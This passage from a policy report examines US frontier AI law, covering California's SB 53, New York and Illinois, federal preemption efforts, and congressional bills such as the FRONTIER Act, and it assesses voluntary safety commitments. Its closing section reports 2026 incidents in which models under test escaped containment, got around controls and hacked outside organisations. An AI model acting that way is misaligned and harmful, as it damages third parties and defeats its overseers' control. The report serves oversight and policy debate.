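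California's SB 53 has a serious gap because its incident-reporting rules may not cover the best-known AI incident of the law's first year. OpenAI seems to agree, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked the state to strengthen the law after the hack.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to older laws. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company for violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents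 in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, the company responded to the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

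The Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer law, could cost a developer far more than the statute written for frontier AI. It allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but it has no overall cap. If a court counted each misled user as a separate violation, a million users would mean $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order that would change how the company operates.

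Private groups are using the same law. In November the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The consumer group Public Citizen is also a plaintiff. The plaintiffs are asking for a court order because only the attorney general can collect penalties under SB 53. No developer appears to have paid one so far.

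On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills, neither of which is law. AB 1 builds on SB 53, while SB 27 would go much further. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *RTFB* that SB 27 would limit the share of computing power a developer could spend on AI research and might allow the state to cap how fast models improve.

### Links to federal standards and voluntary work

The state laws draw on the voluntary arrangements partly by requiring developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice. If a standards body adopted one of NIST's zero drafts on testing, a large developer would have to address that standard. The developer could decide not to follow it, but would have to say so publicly.

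Both acts also let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule. The state must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are about as strict as its own, or stricter. The developer then declares that it will follow the federal document. After that, breaking its requirements counts as breaking the state law.

This could turn a voluntary federal guideline into a binding rule for any developer that chose it. New York would still require copies of the reports. The White House's August 2026 testing framework would be awkward to use this way because the government has not published it.

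SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A Pentagon contract that kept certain test results secret might therefore override part of the duty to publish them. New York's act has no such clause.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace state AI laws with a single, "minimally burdensome" national policy. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The order gave several parts of the government a role:

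- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to identify state laws it considered onerous. It also had to make those states ineligible for part of the money in a $42 billion broadband programme, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws.
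- The FTC had to issue a policy statement on AI.
- White House advisers had to recommend legislation to Congress.

The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus* that two earlier attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws had failed, and that the administration defends its framework by pointing to "woke" state laws such as Colorado's AI act and the RAISE Act.

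The Justice Department needs a legal ground to win a case against a state law, and showing that the law is unwise or expensive is not enough. The most likely ground is the dormant Commerce Clause, which stops states from placing excessive burdens on trade with other states. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, uses this doctrine to argue that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose costs outside the state that far outweigh the local benefits.

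The Supreme Court made it harder to challenge a state law over its effects on other states in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pig farming even though nearly all the affected farms were elsewhere. SB 53 also treats developers inside and outside California alike, which helps its defence. Free speech may be a stronger ground for a challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and other controversial content. A developer could argue that a compulsory safety framework is similar, and the state could answer that a framework contains facts about a product's dangers.

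The funding condition is a different kind of threat in that it would leave a state's law in place but make it expensive to keep. Its legal basis is also uncertain, because Congress controls federal spending and an agency can add a condition to a grant only if a statute allows it.

The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026 concerns companies that distort their AI systems' outputs for undisclosed purposes. Under Trump's order, the FTC was also supposed to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. That theory might matter for a law against biased outputs, but it hardly affects SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which require developers to publish documents and report incidents, not to change their models' outputs. A policy statement also only explains how the FTC interprets its own statute, so a court can disagree.

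### Why an order or a pledge cannot override a statute

The Constitution makes itself, treaties and acts of Congress supreme over state law. A federal regulation can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject, but an executive order can't do so without power granted by Congress.

The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had directed state courts to reconsider the cases of Mexican citizens on death row so that the United States would comply with an international court's ruling. Texas refused, and the Court sided with Texas because the president could not turn that international obligation into binding domestic law on his own.

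The White House Accord has even less force against a state law, since a company's promise to the president does not exempt it from a statute. Executive Order 14409 does not override state law either, because a company can take a voluntary federal test and still comply with a state's reporting requirement. SB 53 has a clause making it inapplicable where federal law preempts it, but this only restates the Constitution, and Congress would have to act before the clause had any effect.

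### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of a national rule point out that AI models cross state borders. Testifying at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country and objected to lawmakers in Sacramento and Albany "dictating AI policy for the entire nation". He fears that a patchwork of confusing, costly rules would hold the country back in its competition with China.

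The point about borders is correct, especially for frontier AI, because a pathogen designed in one state would endanger all of them. Federal agencies also have classified information about foreign hackers and weapons that a state emergency office lacks.

The patchwork complaint is less convincing for these three laws than for AI legislation in general. They share their thresholds and most of their definitions, and a developer can probably write one framework that satisfies them all. The developer would still have to track different deadlines, file New York's disclosure statement and commission Illinois's audit, but that is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". According to Dougherty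 (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market. Thierer could reply that this proves his point, because voters in the other 47 states had no say in these laws.

Supporters of state action mostly argue that without it, there would be no binding rules. When she signed the RAISE Act, Hochul said that the federal government "lags behind". Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

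States can also test rules before Congress applies them nationwide. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, describe an evidence dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, including federal ones, but say California still needs to strengthen outside assessment and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

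The Hugging Face hack is better evidence for treating state laws as experiments than for California's law itself. California learned within eight months that its definition of an incident was too narrow. New York and Illinois, whose laws use much the same template, still have time to fix their definitions before an incident tests them.

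## How Congress could codify or replace voluntary arrangements

Congress can codify a voluntary practice, making it compulsory, or replace it with a different rule. Members proposed both in 2025 and 2026, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law setting safety duties for frontier developers.

### Five routes from voluntary practice to law

Congress can make a voluntary standard binding by naming it in a statute, as it did in 2008 with a toy-safety standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version normally becomes binding after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejects it. This keeps the law up to date but lets a private committee change what manufacturers must do.

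Congress can instead leave the choice to an agency. An agency with authority over a subject can issue a regulation requiring companies to follow a published standard, a practice called incorporation by reference. The regulation covers only the edition it names. If a standards body improved an AI test six months later, companies would still have to run the old one until the agency amended its regulation.

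The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard has to explain why. The act does not give any agency power to regulate AI. But if Congress gave the Commerce Department that power, the department would have to consider any suitable consensus standard before writing its own.

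A safe harbour rewards companies for following a standard without requiring them to. In Ohio, a business that suffers a data breach has a defence to some lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Texas offers a similar defence to a company accused of breaking the state's 2025 AI law if the company found the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework.

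Safe harbours suit a field without settled methods because a company with a better idea can depart from the standard and accept the legal risk. But if the standard is weak, companies get protection for doing very little, and the people they harm may lose their right to compensation.

The government can also require its contractors to meet a standard. The Pentagon's contracts, for example, require many defence suppliers to follow NIST's guidelines on protecting sensitive information. The president can set many such conditions without Congress, but the next president can remove them, so a statute is more durable. In July 2026 the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) announced a bill that would have NIST lead a testing process for AI models and ban agencies from buying systems that can generate child sexual abuse material. Purchasing conditions do not bind developers that sell nothing to the government.

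Finally, Congress can give an industry body legal powers and have a public regulator supervise it. Electricity companies set up a council in 1968 that wrote voluntary standards for keeping the grid running. After a major blackout in 2003, Congress authorized mandatory standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission chose the council's successor to write them. The first mandatory standards took effect in 2007. The commission can approve a standard, send it back or order the body to write one on a particular subject.

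An AI version could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. Its members would then write rules for their smaller competitors, so the regulator would need enough technical staff to recognise a rule that mainly protected the members.

### From a testing standard to a legal duty

One of the NIST AI Consortium's task groups contributes to NIST's zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. That draft could become legally binding if Congress passed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate frontier developers.

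| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| NIST finishes the draft and submits it to a standards body | NIST, with advice from the consortium and the public |
| The standards body adopts, changes or rejects it | The body's members, by consensus |
| The FRONTIER Act becomes law | The House, the Senate and the president |
| The Commerce Department proposes a regulation that makes safety assessors use the standard | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
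| The department considers public comments and issues the final regulation | The under secretary; the director of the Federal Register must also approve the reference to the standard |
| A company challenges the regulation | A federal court |
| An assessor applies the standard to a developer | An independent organisation that the under secretary has licensed |
| The government seeks a penalty from a developer that refuses to cooperate | The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general brings the case; a judge decides it |

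The standard would become binding only when the final regulation took effect. The bill gives the under secretary 180 days after enactment to issue the rules for assessors, but NIST has published only an outline of its testing draft, and standards bodies often take years to agree on a text. The under secretary might therefore have to write the first rules without a standard to adopt.

NIST plans only a general framework, so a regulation based on the finished standard could require assessors to plan and document their work properly but not specify which dangerous abilities they should look for.

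Published methods could also restrain the government. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could stop a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary has published relevant methods, the department would have to apply them before the secretary makes a formal finding. A temporary order would not require this step.

### The Great American AI Act draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer proposal, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that proposal for comment as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, without formally introducing it. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) names four other supporters, two from each party. The sponsors argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according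 to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026).

The draft would write CAISI into law, move it out of NIST and authorize $100 million a year for it, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI would also become a regulator that licenses independent verification organisations, which are private firms that regularly judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate.

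In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls this the best federal framework for frontier AI so far. He expects auditors under Illinois's law to be lenient with the companies that pay them, and he doubts the state has the capacity to run a complicated audit programme. A federal agency could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke careless auditors' licences.

But Bullock opposes the draft as written, mainly because it would override, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Congress has not used this wording before, and he thinks a court would probably apply it to more than the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. He would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

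He also found weak points in the federal rules. CAISI could penalise a developer for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records, but it might have no remedy if the developer ignored the auditor's advice. The draft protects whistleblowers only if they report a violation of federal law, so it would not protect an employee who revealed a serious danger that broke no law.

### The FRONTIER Act

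Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill keeps the earlier draft's provisions on frontier models and drops subjects such as education. It places more duties on larger developers.

| | Who is covered | Main duties |
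|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | One with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
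| Very large frontier developer | One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Have a licensed organisation assess its safety measures at least every six months |

Under the bill, the annual auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework, and the licensed assessor would judge whether the framework is good enough. The White House Accord has no equivalent of the assessor's review. The bill would also add much of what the Accord's audit promise lacks. The company would have to give the auditor access to the records, staff and systems it needs and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. No bill to codify the Accord itself appears to have been introduced.

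The assessor judges whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could use this test to defend a very dangerous model. For example, a company that predicted its model would cure several cancers could argue that a small chance of a pandemic was acceptable. Assessors could also easily disagree about both the benefits and the risk.

If an assessor finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

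The company can ask the department for a quick hearing, but it cannot go to court before a final order unless it has a constitutional claim. In return, the bill would make this process the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the export-control letter that took Fable 5 off the market, although the Commerce Department could have argued that the letter dealt with a different kind of danger.

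The bill is weaker when a company's safety measures are inadequate but the danger is not imminent. The company must explain in writing how it will respond to the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor gives an opinion on the response. The assessment rules do not clearly require the company to make the recommended changes.

Its definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. It covers any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, and any theft of a frontier model's weights. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack within 72 hours.

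The bill would restrict state law more narrowly than the draft, but with no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. This is close to the exchange Bullock wanted. The bill would probably stop the three states from enforcing most of their frontier laws, though they might argue that their existing duties are not "new". Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal act.

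The bill gives CAISI no role. Obernolte's separate bill to put the centre into law would have to do that.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out two days before the Great American AI Act draft. It calls for "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts the duties common to the three state laws and then stops states from regulating the same risks. The company also wants CAISI to become a permanent body with its own funding and access to classified computers.

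Once CAISI has enough staff, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings, along with its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without an evaluation.

Khan's (2026) commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, shows how much this depends on CAISI's capacity. An understaffed centre would miss its deadlines, and models would be released untested. Khan's other main concern is timing. Congress could override the state laws in a day, but building tests and certifying assessors will take years. In the meantime, companies might have no working rules at the state or federal level.

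Anthropic proposed a stronger plan eight days after OpenAI's. Khan compares Anthropic's plan to aviation regulation because it would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before release | Not clearly required | No | Yes, once CAISI is ready |
| Outside auditor | Yes, licensed by CAISI | Yes; the largest developers also need a licensed assessor | Yes, plus assessors certified by CAISI |
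| Power to stop a release | No clear power | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| Penalty | For some failures, such as not hiring an auditor | Up to $1 million a day for most violations; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | "Enforceable consequences", without amounts |
| State laws | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Overrides laws on three subjects, with no end date | Overrides laws on the same frontier risks |
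| CAISI | Becomes a regulator outside NIST | No role | Becomes the main testing body |

### Stricter bills and the Senate talks

Several members of Congress want the government to test models itself. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT), would have the Energy Department test the most advanced systems. Developers would need the department's approval before release, Reason (2025) reported. Those who didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

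A July bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would put the National Security Agency in charge of reviewing new frontier models. Developers would have to submit a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 for each day it remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill would also create an AI risk board based at NIST. It would make the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 mandatory and extend it to a wider range of risks. The bill text from Warner's office defines a frontier model by its abilities, so it could cover a dangerous model that took little computing power to train.

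Congress came closest to a bipartisan Senate bill in September 2026, after new warnings from people in the industry. Majority Leader John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill about catastrophic risks. People on Capitol Hill said no other bill had a chance before 2027, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

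On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz objected. Two weeks earlier, Senator Rand Paul had blocked an AI "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a fellow Republican, in the same way, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026). Despite these objections, Senate leaders could still have scheduled an ordinary debate and vote on either bill.

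The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would replace most of the voluntary arrangements instead of codifying them, since there would be little need to audit models that are illegal to build.

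| Proposal | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026; its frontier provisions moved into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | Advanced by the House Science Committee, June 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Introduced in the Senate, July 2026 |
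| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Blocked by Cruz's objection, 29 September 2026 |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | Talks stalled, September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, September 2026 |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Published by the company; not a bill |

### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

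The new majority will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. Chairs can subpoena documents and call executives to testify, and the law firm WilmerHale expects them to do both (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Casar wants the new Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This ban would be narrower than his September bill.

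President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 senators to end debate. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely but will still need Trump's signature. Until he signs a law or Congress overrides his veto, he keeps control of the executive orders and the task force behind the Accord.

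Some Republicans might support a safety bill. Hawley called for new AI regulations at a hearing on 30 September, putting him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He was also preparing a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. However, a few Republican votes would be very unlikely to overcome a veto.

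A deal over state laws is the more realistic route. Trump opposed federal safety legislation when he signed the Accord, but his administration needs Congress to override state AI laws. Democrats could offer to replace those laws if he accepted binding federal duties. Trahan has already tried this exchange, though Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that she faced significant pushback. An attempt to override state laws without offering anything in return would probably fail. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a block on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

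Congress could also attach AI provisions to a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defence or spending bills. He would then have to accept them or veto the whole bill. This could work for CAISI's funding or a testing requirement, but a complicated regulatory system would be difficult to pass this way.

### Does voluntary work prepare good law?

Supporters of voluntary arrangements argue that they let companies and agencies learn which practices are useful before a legislature requires them. The House proposals fit this account. Leading developers published safety frameworks and system cards before any state required them. California then wrote both into law, and Bullock notes that the Great American AI Act draft copies some of California's provisions almost word for word. Khan thinks transparency rules would be the quickest part of OpenAI's plan to put into effect, because existing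 documents can serve as templates.

The proposals are vaguest in areas where voluntary work has produced the least. OpenAI wants companies to measure their progress towards recursive self-improvement, but no agreed method exists, and the blueprint leaves CAISI to develop one. Khan warns that a duty to monitor something nobody can define will not bind anyone. Her example is a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Research by CAISI or the NIST consortium could help Congress avoid the same problem.

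Voluntary testing can also train future regulators. Bullock argues that the government needs years to build the expertise for complicated regulation and should therefore start now. CAISI has been testing frontier models since 2024. The FRONTIER Act could waste some of that experience because it gives the work to a new under secretary and doesn't mention CAISI.

Critics think voluntary arrangements delay legislation by giving politicians a reason to wait. The evidence for this is mixed. Congress has still not replaced the 2023 White House commitments with regulation, but it is hard to attribute this to the commitments because Congress has also been divided over whether to override state laws. The Accord did not cause the Senate talks to stall either, since Everett and Gold reported the stall hours before the signing.

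There is better evidence that voluntary practice can weaken a law's content. CAISI's current agreements let a developer release a model whatever the tests show, and OpenAI's blueprint would keep it that way. The FRONTIER Act lets companies write their own safety frameworks, much as they do now. It also lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

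A law's effect therefore depends largely on whether it lets officials demand more than companies already do. The FRONTIER Act does this in part by directing the under secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. The under secretary could use that power to turn a vague promise of outside testing into a specific duty, but could also decide that existing practice was good enough and write it into the regulations almost unchanged. In that case, companies would face few new demands, and the states would have lost much of their power to require more.

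## How well voluntary arrangements have worked

Companies have published evidence of keeping about half of the promises they made to the White House in 2023. But good behaviour among signatories does not prove that a pledge changed anything, because companies may be more likely to sign pledges that describe what they already do. Researchers call this a selection effect.

### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

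The most detailed evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers all 16 companies that signed and divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, it splits the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

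Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| The seven that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
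| The eight that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Apple, which signed in 2024 | 13% |
| The six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74% |
| The ten other companies | 41% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, though some signatories develop few models of their own and so have little to protect. The average for encouraging outsiders to report flaws was 34%. The highest average was 92%, for watermarks and similar tools, but companies that made no audio or image models mostly got full marks by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

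All 16 companies in the study belonged to AISIC, the earlier version of the NIST consortium, and each earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum. Wang and colleagues gave no further credit for membership. They found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government non-public information, and it was unclear whether members told each other about risks there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with the government, because of their separate testing agreements.

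Scoring public documents can make a company look worse than it is, because only one of the eight commitments called for publication and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. The method can also make a company look better than it is, because the researchers accepted published claims without inspecting anything. They also gave credit for constructive steps even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

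The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show how much the companies changed after signing. The first seven signatories scored much higher than the next eight, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments. Frontier Model Forum members also scored high, but they are large developers that can afford safety teams and might have scored well without the Forum or the White House.

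### Do companies follow their own safety frameworks?

Most leading American developers now have a safety framework, which is usually more specific than the 2023 commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere lowest at 8%.

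Low scores are unsurprising because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. But a framework combining the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could promise a good deal more by copying each other's best commitments.

The wording of the frameworks makes them hard to enforce. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, so no outsider could show that a company had broken such a promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had done little to specify safeguards against loss of control, and typically described research questions instead.

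According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic, for instance, replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative.

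Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, and xAI failed.

The grades warrant some caution because the institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators and could not verify what companies told them. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable because anyone can check it by comparing the old documents with the new ones.

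Neither assessment tests whether companies do what they promise in their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside checks of compliance remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's view that this may have broken California's frontier AI law. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the claim. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had promised publication, which outsiders can check. They would have had no way to notice a breach of a promise about internal monitoring.

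### Models that reached outside systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three developers disclosed that models under test had reached other organisations' computer systems without permission.

- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that it has detected an autonomous attack on its systems, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible.
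- **23 July:** Anthropic starts to review its own tests, as Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*.
- **30 July:** Anthropic announces that its models reached the systems of three organisations.
- **5 August:** Meta announces that one of its models hacked another company.
- **September:** Anthropic reveals a fourth incident, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.
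- **16 September:** OpenAI publishes *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary process for disclosing behaviour that it did not intend. It includes six reports on behaviour from the previous six months.
- **Late September:** OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties and is still reviewing past activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

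Voluntary disclosure worked better here than might have been expected. OpenAI identified itself within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, which led Anthropic to check 141,006 test runs, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). No law required this review. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic also suspended all its hacking tests that might reach the public internet.

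However, the first public warning came from a victim. Anthropic had records of its incidents but discovered the incidents only when it searched in response to a competitor's trouble. If another developer announces nothing, the public cannot tell whether it had no incidents or never searched for them. Even OpenAI publicly disclosed only some of its incidents, according to California's lawsuit.

A company may also have commercial reasons to disclose. In Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London says that a warning about an unreleased model's hacking abilities "conveniently serves as an ad for it". That may be true of some of the wording, but the publicity also brought lawsuits and subpoenas.

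American officials reacted much more slowly than the companies. The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and California sued OpenAI nearly five weeks after that.

### What a mandatory regime would have changed

Under a 72-hour reporting deadline like the one in the FRONTIER Act, officials might have learned of the Hugging Face hack a few days sooner. That could matter a great deal if a model were still attacking someone.

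The larger gain would have been a more complete count of incidents, because an agency with the power to demand test logs could have counted OpenAI's incidents itself and told every other large developer to search its records. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach in similar terms, with companies designing their own safeguards and government bodies able to verify their claims.

The deadline for reporting an incident usually starts when a company discovers it, so a company that never reads its logs may never have to report one. New York's deadline can start before a developer is certain that an incident has occurred, which helps, but a duty to review test logs regularly would help more.

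Reporting also comes too late to prevent an incident. Anthropic attributed its first three incidents to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, the security lab Irregular, which left the models connected to the internet. In Meta's case, a testing partner's error gave the model access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A rule requiring someone to confirm that a model is isolated before each test might have prevented these incidents, but it might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which got around the controls meant to contain them.

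The two partners' involvement complicates the case for outside evaluation, because an independent tester may measure a model's abilities well but run the test unsafely. A mandate for more outside testing would therefore need safety rules for the testers too.

### Responsible Care

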